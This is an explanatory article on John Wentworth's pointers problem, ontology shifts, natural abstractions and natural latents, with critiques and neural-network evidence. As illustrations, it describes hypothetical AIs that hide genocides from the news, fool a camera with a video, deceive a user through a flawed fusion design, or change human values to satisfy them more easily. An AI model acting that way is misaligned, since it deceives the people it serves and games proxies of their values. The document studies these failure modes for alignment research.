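# John Wentworth's pointers problem and natural abstractions as an answer to ontology shifts

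## The pointers problem: values defined inside a world-model

The pointers problem is the question of what the things in a person's model of the world correspond to, either in an AI's model or in the world itself. It matters for AI alignment, the study of how to build artificial intelligence that does what people want. People care about friends, forests and the happiness of strangers, but they know of these things only by inference, using their models of the world. An AI that serves their values may have a different and better model. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher who publishes mostly on the forum LessWrong, put the question in this form in *The Pointers Problem* (2020) and gave it a simple mathematical setting.

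A world-model is an agent's internal account of what exists and how it behaves. A parent's world-model, for instance, includes children, germs and the way germs make children ill. Mathematically, a world-model is a probability model over many variables. Observables are the variables whose values the agent can read from its data, such as the number on a thermometer. A latent variable, or latent, is one the agent has to infer, as the parent infers an infection from the thermometer, the flushed face and the cough. An ontology is the set of things and properties a world-model uses to describe the world, and an ontology shift replaces one ontology with another. LessWrong's entry *Ontological crisis* gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God. Goals based on a religious view of life may then stop making sense, and the person has to rebuild their preferences on the new view.

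### The agent and its utility function

Wentworth uses a textbook agent as a stand-in for a human being. Its world-model is a causal graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects and probabilities say how strongly each cause acts. Write X for all the variables in the graph and A for the agent's actions. A utility function u gives a number to every way in which X could turn out, and the agent picks the actions that maximise

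E[u(X) | do(A)].

E is the expectation, an average weighted by the model's probabilities. The "do" means that the agent considers what setting A would cause and ignores whatever A would merely be evidence for. This is standard causal decision theory. Wentworth also assumes a sharp boundary between the agent and its environment, which avoids the puzzles that arise when an agent is part of the world it reasons about.

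The problem is that most of the variables in X are latent, so u is mostly a function of things people infer rather than observe. Eyes register photon counts and ears register vibrations, but the variables that matter to people are trees, cars and other people. Low-level variables are latent too, since even a perfect reasoner could not recover the position of every atom in a tree from a video of it.

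The model is also far too large to compute in full. Wentworth borrows a trick from programming, where a program can hold an infinite list in finite memory by storing a rule for generating the entries and computing only the ones it needs. An agent can treat its world-model and utility function the same way. Suppose u is a sum of terms f₁(X₁) + f₂(X₂) + … and a decision affects only X₃. The agent then only needs to compare f₃(X₃) across its options. Similarly, someone can value the happiness of a particular stranger in Mumbai without ever thinking about that stranger, because hardly anything they do predictably affects him or her.

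The agent therefore never computes u itself, only an estimate of it (the expectation above), and it may never learn how good that estimate was. In a later review of his own post, Wentworth gives the example of a customer who pays to have a name engraved on a plaque aboard a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If the engraver leaves the name off, the customer will probably never find out, but the customer still wanted the name on the plaque. The agent in the model would turn down a forged photograph offered in place of the engraving, because its present world-model predicts a blank plaque and u depends on the plaque. In this sense the agent cares about u and uses the estimate only as a guide. An assistant that tried to raise the estimate could do so by deceiving the person it was helping.

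But the inputs to u are variables in somebody's model, and they may not correspond to anything in the world. Wentworth therefore calls it a "type error" to talk about values being satisfied outside the model. In the pointers problem, he asks what functions of what variables, if any, in the environment or in another world-model correspond to the agent's latents, and how to define "correspond" precisely enough to use it in an AI's objective. The name comes from the way latents feel to the agent, which is like pointers to real things rather than parts of a model. Some latents, such as "tree", plausibly do point to something, while "perpetual motion machine" presumably does not. "Tree" picks out a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and an alien with a very different world-model could notice that studying one tree yields information about others.

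### Three failures

An AI that wants to learn someone's values might show the person pictures from different possible worlds and ask for a ranking. In one of Wentworth's worlds, a genocide is happening unnoticed in an obscure country. Unless the AI already knows that this matters, few of its pictures will show it, and the person will rank that world about the same as a similar one without the genocide. The pictures that do show mass graves are of news broadcasts, and the person ranks those worlds low. From such rankings the AI learns to keep genocides out of the news. This happens because the rankings reflect the person's estimate of u rather than u itself, and the pictures contain too little information to make that estimate a good one. An AI that optimises the estimate will find whatever biases it upward.

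A natural repair is to have the person rank the AI's possible actions instead of pictures. This would work for a reasoner with unlimited computing power, an accurate world-model and a place in that model for everything the AI might do, but humans have none of these. A premodern thinker asked to approve a programme of genetic engineering, for example, would have no place for it in their world-model. The accuracy requirement is also unclear, because accuracy normally means success in predicting sense data, whereas this repair needs the person to be accurate about latents. That presupposes that the latents have true values. As Wentworth points out, the diagnosis of the genocide case presupposes this too, because an estimate can only fall short of u if u has a value.

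The ghost case removes the presupposition, because its latent has no counterpart outside the model. Someone values the happiness of ghosts, and wants them to be happy, not just to think that they are. What should an AI do for this person if there are no ghosts? One could reply that if there are no ghosts, none of them is unhappy. *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (2021), by Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, changes the case to meet that reply. It imagines a community whose whole morality, including honesty and the ban on murdering relatives, rests on pleasing the ghosts of ancestors. If people's beliefs already settled how they would react to learning the truth, a good enough AI could infer that reaction and respect it. So Demski adds that they would not trust their own reaction. They might keep the old rules and drop the explanation. They might throw out everything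 they had ever justified by ghosts and be left with physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or they might try to work out which values the belief had warped. u does not determine which of these would be right.

A commenter replied that most of a person's values do not depend on any single latent variable and would survive its loss. That is a fair point about ghosts, at least for most modern people, but it would be weaker if the latent variable were "person" or "happiness".

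Wentworth's other case concerns strangers whose happiness will never depend on anything a given person does. In each of that person's decisions, the terms of u for those strangers are the same for every option, so they don't affect the choice. Someone who cares deeply about the strangers and someone indifferent to them could therefore behave identically for a lifetime, and an AI that learned values from behaviour could not tell the two apart. This happens even with a perfectly rational agent, because behaviour reflects only the agent's estimates, and only estimates of variables coupled to its choices. It would matter in practice because an AI may well be able to affect more people than the person it learned from could, and so may face choices that do affect those strangers.

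### The dilemma

Suppose the AI has the human's exact utility function, u. It still needs a world-model to plan with. If it uses the human's model, every input to u is well defined, but the model may predict badly and so lead to bad plans. If it uses its own model, it may predict well, but the latents that u takes as inputs may not exist in that model, leaving u undefined for the outcomes the AI predicts. Wentworth calls this "Rock and a hard place". Engineering a better model for the AI does not solve the problem, because it also depends on the human's model, which the designers cannot choose.

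Demski's example of depression shows how this could happen with a respectable concept. People talk about depression as one hidden condition that causes low mood, bad sleep and so on, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose humans could not grasp this network of symptoms, and an AI modelled it in detail without any single variable for depression. The humans want depression gone. The AI should not adopt the goal of convincing them that it is gone, and it would waste its better understanding if it planned with their cruder model. Demski traces the difficulty to an ambiguity in latents, which are both tools for prediction and commitments about what exists. People invent them for convenience and then attach value to them.

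Both halves of the dilemma are only possibilities. Trees perhaps pose no dilemma, because the human concept predicts well enough and any capable model would have something like it. The severity of the pointers problem depends on how many of the things people value are like ghosts rather than trees, which the formal set-up doesn't specify.

### De Blanc's corridor

Nine years earlier, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) described much the same problem for a single agent that changes its own world-model. His example is an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. When the agent adopts quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects and may be missing from the new ontology altogether, so the goal no longer clearly refers to anything. An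 agent could avoid this by defining utility over its raw inputs, which stay the same whatever theory it holds. De Blanc rejects that solution because an agent's builders care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy that the agent may try to manipulate. Wentworth prefers u to its estimate for a very similar reason.

De Blanc also tried a method in which each ontology is a finite set of hidden states, with probabilities for how each action moves the agent between states and for what its sensors show in each state. A map φ takes each state of the new ontology to a probability distribution over states of the old one, and a second map goes the other way. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states, weighted by their probabilities under φ. A program searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total discrepancy between the two ontologies' predictions.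 It translates a state into the other ontology, predicts the effect of an action there, translates the result back, and measures how far this differs from a direct prediction. It does this in both directions and also compares the sensor readings.

In de Blanc's test, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to be at the right-hand end, then discovers that there are five cells. The best of ten runs matched each end and the cell next to it with their counterparts in the old corridor, and split the new middle cell almost evenly between the two old inner cells (0.503 and 0.496). Under this map the agent still wants to be at the right-hand end, as intuition suggests.

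The test was easy because the agent's sensors tell it when it has reached an end of the corridor, so its goal could be translated using sensor data alone. A goal of standing in the old second cell would have been harder to translate. The same map gives full utility to the new second cell and about half to the middle one, but it doesn't determine whether half matches what the agent wanted. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said it requires too much computation for large ontologies. It also assumes that both ontologies share the same sensors and actions, which can be true when one agent revises its beliefs but generally isn't true of a human and an AI. De Blanc left the case of replaced sensors or motors to others.

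The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing Wentworth's post, found its question important but not very novel, and sketched an answer in which every hypothesis an agent considers must refine one fixed ontology. Kosoy considered de Blanc's paper closely related, differing mainly in that it uses hidden-state models instead of causal graphs and one agent instead of two. Having two agents makes the problem harder than this comparison suggests, because an agent going through its own ontology shift has both models, whereas an AI has no direct access to the human's model and must reconstruct it from behaviour or from the brain.

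### Demski's pointers

Wentworth took the name from Demski, who had been writing about "pointers" to value for some years. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018) considers an AI that learns from examples what counts as building a bridge. If the AI learns to recognise bridge-building in its camera feed, it can meet its goal by playing a video of bridge-building in front of the camera. Demski therefore considers a design that learns the goal as a property of states in the AI's world-model, which distinguishes a video of a bridge from a real one. This design could also cope with an ontology shift by relearning the property from the old examples whenever the model changed. But the examples fit another hypothesis at least as well as the intended one: "building a bridge" means being one of the situations that humans recorded and labelled as bridge-building. No further example can rule this out, because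 the hypothesis fits whatever label humans give.

In Wentworth's version of the problem, the AI has to find the right concept in someone else's model, whereas the bridge-building AI has to find it in its own. Demski endorsed the 2020 post as an explanation of the problem he had been getting at, but readers understood it in different ways, so he separated the problems involved in the 2021 list. The first is the problem of amplified values. Humans lack the processing power to evaluate whole worlds, so someone has to say what would count as a better evaluation by their own standards. The compressed pointer problem asks how a small amount of information could direct an AI to learn values that nobody can write down in full. For identifiability, Demski cites the researcher Stuart Armstrong's result that too many utility functions fit any record of behaviour, and that a preference for simple hypotheses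 does not help and may even pick a function with the sign reversed. The fourth problem is ontology mismatch, which the depression example illustrates. The last is manipulation, since an AI told to satisfy human values has a reason to change them into values that are easier to satisfy.

Demski reads Wentworth's post as mainly about ontology mismatch and partly about amplification. Wentworth agreed with most of this in a comment, but thought "amplification" was the wrong word for getting a more precise reading of one's values. He wrote that people probably never evaluate their values at all, and instead compare actions whose effects differ in fairly simple ways. Amplification, in his view, would let them compare actions whose effects differ in more complicated ways.

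Demski's list can also be used to check the original post's claim that its various failures all arise because utility is a function of latents. The claim is true if "latent" just means hidden. But if an AI's ontology matched the human's exactly, the ghost problem would disappear, since the AI would have a ghost variable too. The under-reported genocide and the uninformative behaviour towards strangers would remain problems, because they require only that some variables be hidden from the human or irrelevant to the human's choices. Translating concepts perfectly from one model to another would therefore solve only the part of the pointers problem that concerns ontology.

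### Would understanding our words be enough?

In the comments under Wentworth's post, the alignment researcher Richard Ngo asked why the problem would not solve itself, since a highly capable AI will probably understand very well what people mean by English words, and even what wiser versions of them would want those words to refer to. Wentworth answered that an AI can know what someone means without acting on it. Suppose training rewards an AI for getting a person to press a button, and the person promises to press it in return for a design for a fusion power generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still hand over a design with side effects that the person will notice only after pressing the button.

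Ngo accepted this and said that it was a different problem. The post had asked which variables correspond to which, and an English sentence can identify those. The remaining problem is how to make an agent care about a given function of variables in its own world-model, which Ngo proposed to call the "motivation problem". It arises even without ghosts, since an alien might come to share our understanding of happiness after a long conversation and still not care whether humans are happy.

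Adam Shimi, also an alignment researcher, challenged Ngo's premise that English would pick out the right variables, which Ngo had stated without argument. An AI's concept of a fusion generator might include only the most efficient way of achieving fusion, while the human concept also includes safety. Successive theories in physics have likewise used the word "gravity" for rather different things. Another commenter distinguished an AI whose concepts pick out the same things in the world as ours do from one that is only very good at predicting how people will react to words. It is not obvious that getting better at predicting these reactions ever produces concepts that match ours.

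Wentworth replied differently, arguing that even if the right variables exist in the AI, people still need some way to identify them before they can build a training signal on them. He described the pointers problem as specifying what one means well enough for the specification to be usable, assuming someone else has solved the problem of getting an AI to follow it.

Wentworth has the stronger case on the wording, because Ngo quoted only the opening question of the definition and left out the next sentence, which is about how to turn the correspondence into an objective for an AI. Ngo's distinction is still worth keeping. The indifferent alien and the believer in ghosts need different remedies, and Wentworth granted that whether a concept has any counterpart is only part of the pointers problem. The exchange does not settle whether a capable AI's concepts would match human ones. Ngo offered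 no evidence that they would, and Shimi's generator shows only that they might not. After GPT-4 appeared, a commenter pointed out that language models asked to pass the butter pick the right butter. That supports Ngo for everyday requests, though the human world-model already works well for butter and needs no translation. For harder cases, Ngo's argument needs some reason to expect different minds to arrive at the same concepts. From 2021, Wentworth himself tried to supply one, under the name of natural abstractions.

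## The natural abstraction hypothesis and the evidence for it

A natural abstraction is a high-level concept that a wide range of minds would come to use because of how the world is structured. If the things people value are natural abstractions, an AI with a different world-model would still have variables that correspond to them, and cases like the ghosts would be exceptions. In April 2021 Wentworth announced a project to find out whether this is so. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* splits the hypothesis into three claims:

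- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary much smaller than the system holds everything about it that matters far away.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in ordinary thought and speech.
- Convergence: many kinds of mind learn roughly the same summaries.

Wentworth treated abstractability and human-compatibility as empirical claims, and hoped to prove theorems about convergence.

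### Why different minds might share concepts

A gas can be modeled as a box of balls that bounce off each other and the walls without losing energy. Someone who knows the position and speed of every ball to a few decimal places can predict the next few collisions. But each collision magnifies the error, and before long the predictions are no better than guesses. Collisions don't change the number of balls, the volume of the box or the total energy, so these three numbers are all that anyone, however intelligent, can use to predict the gas much later. The ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, works for the same reason.

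Noise destroys information about small details over distance, much as chaos does over time. An engineer can describe a resistor by a single number, its resistance, because the jostling of its molecules has no traceable effect on distant parts of the circuit. A mouse running from a cat needs to know where the cat is and which way it is heading, but the movements of individual hairs don't affect the mouse in any way it could predict. A flea on the cat might need to know about the hairs, so what counts as "far away" depends on where the observer is. A mind could in principle simulate every particle instead of using such summaries, but the computing power required grows exponentially. The argument for convergence therefore applies to minds with limited resources, which must all discard most of the detail and end up keeping much the same few facts.

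Soto (2024), in *Natural abstractions are observer-dependent*, suggested to Wentworth that pressure would be no use to someone who cared only about the position of one particular particle. Wentworth answered that it would be useful if that person had to predict the particle's later position from earlier data on the gas. Pressure, temperature and volume summarise almost everything that the earlier state reveals about the later one. This holds only if the two times are far enough apart for chaos to destroy the other information, but within that limit Wentworth seems to be right, because the information is lost whatever the observer cares about.

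A natural abstraction can also be too large for anyone to memorize, such as the typical DNA sequence of a tree species. Trees of one species have similar DNA, so that sequence is informative about trees all over the world. If the Earth were destroyed and one tree survived, most of its sequence would not help predict anything far away and would no longer be a natural abstraction. Wentworth argues that people can refer to such a summary, and even learn things about it, without ever computing it. Latents like "tree" in the pointers problem seem to work the same way.

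### Why the concepts have to be discrete

In 2023 the alignment researchers Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner split convergence into four claims. Claim 1a is that most minds draw their concepts from the same small body of information. Claim 1b is that the concepts they use are roughly discrete, with gaps between them. Claim 1c is that any general-purpose mind can learn any of these concepts when it needs to, as someone who has never seen snow can learn the idea from a few examples. Claim 1d is that humans and machine-learning models both belong to this class of minds.

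Their example of a rotating gear shows why 1a alone would not be enough. The gear has a rotation speed ω and a temperature T, and an observer can estimate either from almost any patch of it, but no observer can recover the exact motion of a single atom. Suppose one mind tracks ω and T, while another tracks the mixture ω^α · T^β for some numbers α and β. Varying α and β smoothly gives a continuous family of concepts, so an AI could have a concept very close to a human one but not identical to it, and a handful of examples would not reveal the difference. According to 1b, minds use rotation speed and temperature rather than arbitrary mixtures of the two, so pointing roughly at a concept is enough to single it out.

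Wentworth's evidence that concepts are discrete is that people learn what a word means from very few examples, which would be impossible if every slight variation were a possible meaning. A commenter objected that concepts ought to shift gradually with a mind's values, senses and training. Wentworth replied with the example of sorting points that form six clumps. Different methods draw the boundaries in slightly different places, and a bad method may find only two or three clumps, but there is no continuous range of answers between six clumps and one. Values affect which concepts a mind uses (an alien with no interest in the Earth's surface would probably have no concept of a tree), but on Wentworth's view they don't affect which concepts are available, so someone could specify a human concept without first having a detailed model of human values.

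The argument from chaos supports 1a much better than 1b. If energy and particle number are conserved in the collisions, any combination of the two is also conserved, and an observer who tracks two suitable combinations can predict the gas just as well as one who tracks the plain quantities. Preferring the plain quantities requires a further reason. They may be simpler, or appear separately in more places, but the gas example alone doesn't establish that.

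### The planned test

To test abstractability, Wentworth planned to simulate realistic systems in fine detail and check whether a few numbers could hold all the information that reached distant parts. Human-compatibility would depend on whether people had words for those numbers. To test convergence, he would train AI systems in an environment whose abstractions he already knew and look for those abstractions inside the systems. The eventual goal was an "abstraction thermometer", a program that finds the abstractions in any environment and writes them out in a standard form. Someone could then apply it to the real world and see whether it identified trees and cars.

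The hypothesis was computationally hard to test because calculating directly what one part of a system reveals about a distant part requires averaging over every possible state of everything in between. Wentworth had a method for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. In a randomly wired linear network, two distant regions of 110 variables each shared only about three to ten dimensions of information. This modestly supports abstractability but has no bearing on human-compatibility, because people have no concepts for the parts of a random network.

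Wentworth hoped to extend the method by treating more realistic systems as approximately linear within small regions. Six months later the project update, also titled *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, reported that this had failed. Chaos determines which information survives, but looking at a small region can't reveal it, because a chaotic system keeps returning close to its earlier states by a long loop that leaves the region. A reader who tried a related idea on simulated particles also found that the numbers exploded, even for an arrangement that looked stable. Wentworth went back to theory, and wrote in the update that a program for extracting abstractions from a simulation now felt very close.

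In the summer of 2022, Wentworth ran some fairly simple checks on networks that recognise handwritten digits. The following March, Chan, Lang and Jenner complained that there had been no major test almost two years after the announcement, although testing was the original reason for developing the theory. They thought ordinary research on the insides of neural networks was already making progress on the question. Wentworth replied that he had plenty of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all of it was easy to show to others. For the details he was still unsure about, he said, it was hard to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing. Choosing experiments this way may be sensible for one researcher, but it gives everyone else little evidence for judging the hypothesis. Most of the public evidence comes from people who were not testing Wentworth's hypothesis.

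### Evidence from neural networks

Chris Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that image-recognition networks of several designs develop detectors for edges and curves. But these detectors are close to the best possible way to encode small patches of an image, so finding them in different networks is only weak evidence that the networks share concepts like "dog". There was also early evidence against the hypothesis. In 2023 Bilal Chughtai, Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra, and found that networks with the same design learned different representations of the same task.

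A neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, called a representation, and inputs that it treats as similar get similar lists. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks grow, their representations converge on a single model of reality, whether they learn from text, images or something else. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They gave 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia to image models and the captions to language models. For each picture and its caption, they found the ten nearest neighbours in each model and measured how much the two sets overlapped. More capable language models shared more neighbours with the image models.

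Two groups re-examined this result in 2026. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that some similarity scores rise with network size even when the representations are unrelated. Larger networks can represent each input with a longer list of numbers, which produces more chance similarity. Deeper networks also have more layers to compare, which raises the score because researchers usually report the best match. To correct for this in 204 pairs of image and language models, the group shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their pictures, recomputed the scores many times, and counted only similarity above what the shuffled data produced.

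The correction removed most of the convergence in overall structure. On one standard measure of that structure, the correlation between similarity and the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. When similarity was measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge on which things are near each other, but not on how far apart they are.

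In a collection of 1,024 items, an item's ten nearest neighbours are the closest one per cent, and some may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) kept the neighbourhood at ten and enlarged the collection to 15 million items. The overlap between an image model's neighbours and a language model's fell from 0.135, or a little more than one shared neighbour in ten, to 0.008. For example, given a picture of a car, both models may pick the only other car in a small collection. In a large one, the image model finds a car in the same pose and the language model finds a caption about the same make of car, so their choices no longer match even though both are reasonable.

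When Koepke and colleagues let the neighbourhood grow in proportion to the collection, the overlap stayed stable. They also compared image and language models on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. The two kinds of model largely agreed on how the categories relate to each other, with a correlation of 0.79, against 0.94 for the least similar pair of image models. Across all the individual pictures, agreement between image and language models was only 51 to 58 per cent of what image models reached with each other. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words, so missing detail in the captions is not the whole explanation. The 2024 trend of overlap rising with ability also weakened, as recent language models that do better on reasoning tests overlapped with image models less than it predicted.

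*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the collapse is at least partly an effect of scale, because ten neighbours in a larger collection lie closer to the original item and set a stricter standard. On this account, what two models share depends on the criterion. The correction is fair, but it can't explain the whole gap, because overlap within pairs of image models and within pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 under the same stricter standard. Convergence also varies from one input to another. *Modulating Cross-Modal Convergence with Single-Stimulus, Intra-Modal Dispersion* (2026) measures how closely vision models converge on each image, and uses this to choose images that raise or lower the agreement between vision and language.

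These results are worse for the Platonic hypothesis than for Wentworth's. His hypothesis requires two minds to have the same high-level concepts, not to arrange all their examples identically, and if they had the same concepts, we would expect roughly this agreement about broad categories. But neighbour scores compare arrangements of examples and don't identify individual concepts. They can't show whether a network represents a gear's rotation speed or some mixture of speed and temperature, so they don't test whether the concepts are discrete.

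### Too many concepts, or too similar minds

Charlie Steiner, another alignment researcher, worried that there are too many natural abstractions. If several slightly different versions of a concept are all natural, knowing that an AI uses a natural one doesn't tell us which one. *Contra Steiner on Too Many Natural Abstractions* answers that naturalness comes in degrees. A concept is more natural the more strongly efficient learning methods favour it, and AIs would end up with the most natural version. For human values, the post's guess is that this version would be a minimal core rather than the ideal values themselves. A commenter replied that the AI would then learn something other than what people want, which sounds like the original problem. The reply to Steiner is more convincing for trees than for human values, because little depends on whether the AI's concept of a tree includes bamboo.

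Another critic, writing on LessWrong, argued that when minds do share concepts, it is almost entirely because the minds are alike. A system with a black-and-white camera will not form the concept "blue". Goals also affect which concepts a system forms. Suppose two programs each control a six-by-six grid of pixels and can turn any pixel black or white. One scores points for a black top half and a white bottom half, the other for a white rim and a black middle. If both programs have to be short, the first will probably use the concept "top half" and the second "middle square", although their worlds are identical.

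One commenter's answer was to put both players on the same board, where each would need the other's concepts to predict what the other will do. A simpler answer is that the game contains no noise, chaos or distance, because every pixel is visible at once and stays as it is until the player changes it. The argument for convergence relies on these features, and without them only the players' goals determine their concepts. A real-life case, traditional Polynesian navigation, is harder to dismiss. The navigators keep track of a voyage by imagining a third island and following its position against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, while the navigators found Western maps just as baffling. Both groups had human brains and knew the same ocean, but they had different tools and methods. Outsiders eventually understood the system, as claim 1c predicts.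 But an AI's designers would prefer that it have a concept by default, which is much more than being able to learn it after years of study.

The critic also asked what would count as evidence against the hypothesis if its defenders can attribute every failure to different senses, goals or surroundings. The best answer is that Wentworth's version implies discrete concepts, so it would count against his version if capable minds had a continuous range of tree-like concepts, each slightly different from the next.

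### Is the shared structure in the world or in the data?

A 2026 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum challenges the gas example. To define the entropy of a gas, physicists divide its possible states into cells and count them, but the laws of physics don't determine how large the cells should be. Temperature also has a different microscopic basis in a gas of molecules than in radiation. The essay argues more generally that physical theories don't turn smoothly into one another. For example, the structure of space and time changes abruptly in the limit where relativity becomes Newton's physics. An AI that learned about the world at a very different scale might therefore have an ontology that doesn't translate into ours.

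The point about entropy is correct but does little to weaken Wentworth's argument, because his example relies on energy, particle number and volume, none of which depends on the choice of cells. We should also expect temperature to have several microscopic bases, since a summary discards microscopic detail. The essay's point about data is stronger. Today's networks learn from photographs that people chose to take and text that people chose to write. If an image model and a language model both have a concept of a car, that may be because humans photograph cars and write about them. *Reality and Practice*, a 2026 conference paper, makes a similar point about the Platonic hypothesis. It accepts that representations converge, but argues that they converge on a statistic of what occurs together in the data, and that this doesn't justify talk of an underlying reality.

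Existing experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because nearly all the networks tested learned from human records. The difference may not matter much for an AI trained on such records, since it would pick up human concepts either way. It would matter for an AI that learned mostly from its own experiments, because only Wentworth's explanation gives a reason to expect that AI to learn human concepts.

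Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, is more pessimistic. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth guesses that Yudkowsky basically rejects the hypothesis and expects AIs to have alien ontologies, at least where it matters. Yudkowsky's comment on that post was milder. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI, because electrons are part of the world it has to predict. He expects much larger differences in concepts that involve the AI's own workings. For example, an AI might have no concept like "easy to understand", because easiness is not part of the environment and the AI has no such thing as effort. Human happiness is harder to classify. It is part of the AI's environment, as electrons are, but people understand it partly from their own experience, which an AI may not be able to do.

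## Natural latents and the conditions for translating a concept

Wentworth hoped to prove that minds converge on the same concepts, and his first theorems dealt with systems of unlimited size. The telephone theorem is named after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Suppose Y₁ affects Y₂, Y₂ affects Y₃ and so on, with no other connections. Each step can lose information about Y₁ but can't add any, so the amount that reaches Yₙ levels off as n grows. In the limit, each variable gives the same probabilities for Y₁ as the next one does. In a gas, for example, information about the energy is passed on, while information about the positions of the molecules is lost.

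Wentworth's second definition, resampling, doesn't require the variables to be arranged in a line. The procedure picks a variable at random and replaces its value with a new one, drawn from its probabilities given all the other variables. After many repetitions, the only information left about the original values is information that several variables held at once. A gear's rotation speed would be preserved, because the speed of any redrawn patch can be worked out from the rest of the gear.

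Nate Soares, who had worked on a similar idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, questioned Wentworth at length about the mathematics in 2022 and published a critical review in 2023. A central theorem about resampling turned out to need infinitely many variables. Soares objected that it therefore did not apply to a concept like "window", since there are only finitely many windows. Chan, Lang and Jenner made a similar objection about distance. A gear's rotation speed matters to someone a few feet away, but noise wipes out information about it long before that information could reach another galaxy, so it would not survive in the infinite limit. They also pointed out that the telephone theorem, which Wentworth had cited as a reason to expect small summaries, puts no limit on the size of the surviving summary and holds even for a line that loses no information.

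Wentworth agreed that the theory had to cover finite systems and admitted he had been overexcited about small summaries. Later that year, he and his collaborator David Lorell introduced natural latents in *Natural Latents* (2023). The new theorems need only two variables, and the proofs track how small errors in the assumptions add up to an error in the conclusion. In a paper with the same main title, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) applied a stricter version of the definition to translating between world-models.

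### Mediation and redundancy

In the paper, two agents, Alice and Bob, have different world-models of the same environment. Both models contain the observables X₁ and X₂, which could be two separate regions of a gas, and Alice and Bob agree on the probability of every combination of their values. The models may differ in everything else, including their latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent Bob uses. In the pointers problem, Alice would be the human and Bob the AI.

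For a latent Λ, the two conditions are:

- Mediation: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). Once an agent knows Λ, learning X₁ tells it nothing more about X₂.
- Redundancy: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability 1, for some functions f₁ and f₂. An agent can work out Λ from either observable alone.

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent and Bob's latent both satisfy mediation, because a good model should explain why its observables are related. A natural latent also satisfies redundancy. The temperature of a gas is approximately a natural latent over two well-separated regions, since a thermometer in either region gives the same reading and the regions' molecules are otherwise unrelated.

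Both conditions have approximate versions, with errors measured in bits. The mediation error is the information that X₁ and X₂ still share once Λ is fixed. The redundancy error is H(Λ | X₁) or H(Λ | X₂), the average uncertainty about Λ that remains after observing only X₁ or only X₂.

### Why a natural latent translates

The central theorem is that any mediator determines any redundant latent. Let M be a mediator and let R = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) be redundant. Fix a value m of M. Given m, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. But they are both equal to R. For any value r, this means that

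P(R = r | m) = P(f₁(X₁) = r | m) · P(f₂(X₂) = r | m) = P(R = r | m)².

Only 0 and 1 equal their own squares, so given m, each value of R is either certain or impossible. R is therefore a function of M.

Bob's latent is a mediator by assumption. If Alice's latent is natural, it is redundant, so it is a function of Bob's. This requires the agents to agree on predictions, because f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) have to be equal in Bob's model as well as in Alice's. If both agents use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other, so they differ only in how they label the same information.

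Only a natural latent gives Alice this guarantee. Bob could use X₁ as his latent, because once X₁ is fixed it has no variation left to share with X₂. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also a function of X₂ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

This half of the result is weaker than it may sound, because it relies on a Bob who keeps one observable in full instead of summarising it, which a mind with limited memory would often avoid. A concept that fails redundancy may still translate into the models of many realistic agents, but Alice can't be sure that it will without knowing more about Bob.

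Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two photographs of the same bicycle. Let C be its colour, red or blue, and let N₁ and N₂ record whether each photograph has a speck of dust on it. All three are independent fair bits, with X₁ = (C, N₁) and X₂ = (C, N₂). C is a natural latent because either photograph shows the colour, and once the colour is fixed, only the unrelated specks remain. C is a function of any mediator Bob uses. Suppose Alice uses (C, N₁) instead of C. This is also a mediator, but the second photograph contains no information about N₁. If Bob uses C, he can't recover N₁, so the translation loses one bit.

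### When natural latents exist

Many pairs of observables have no natural latent. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are fair bits that agree 90 per cent of the time. All four combinations of values are possible, so redundancy requires f₁(0) = f₂(0), f₁(0) = f₂(1) and f₁(1) = f₂(0). Then f₁(0) = f₁(1), so the latent is a constant. The bits are still correlated given a constant, so mediation fails and there is no exact natural latent. The obvious approximations are poor too. A constant has a mediation error of about 0.53 bits, while using X₁ as the latent gives a redundancy error of about 0.47 bits.

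Two single flips of a coin of unknown bias have no good natural latent, because one flip gives little information about the bias, but larger batches of flips can have one. In the paper's worked example, someone flips a coin 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch (in effect, whether heads or tails came up more often) is almost redundant, since someone who sees only the second batch can usually guess it. The remaining uncertainty about that median averages 0.058 bits, mostly from coins whose bias is within about 0.03 of 0.5.

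The theorem bounds the uncertainty about the median, given the bias, by the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error. This bound is about 0.12 bits, compared with one bit for someone who knows nothing about the coin. The example shows that the theorem can give a useful bound for finite data, which is what Soares had asked for.

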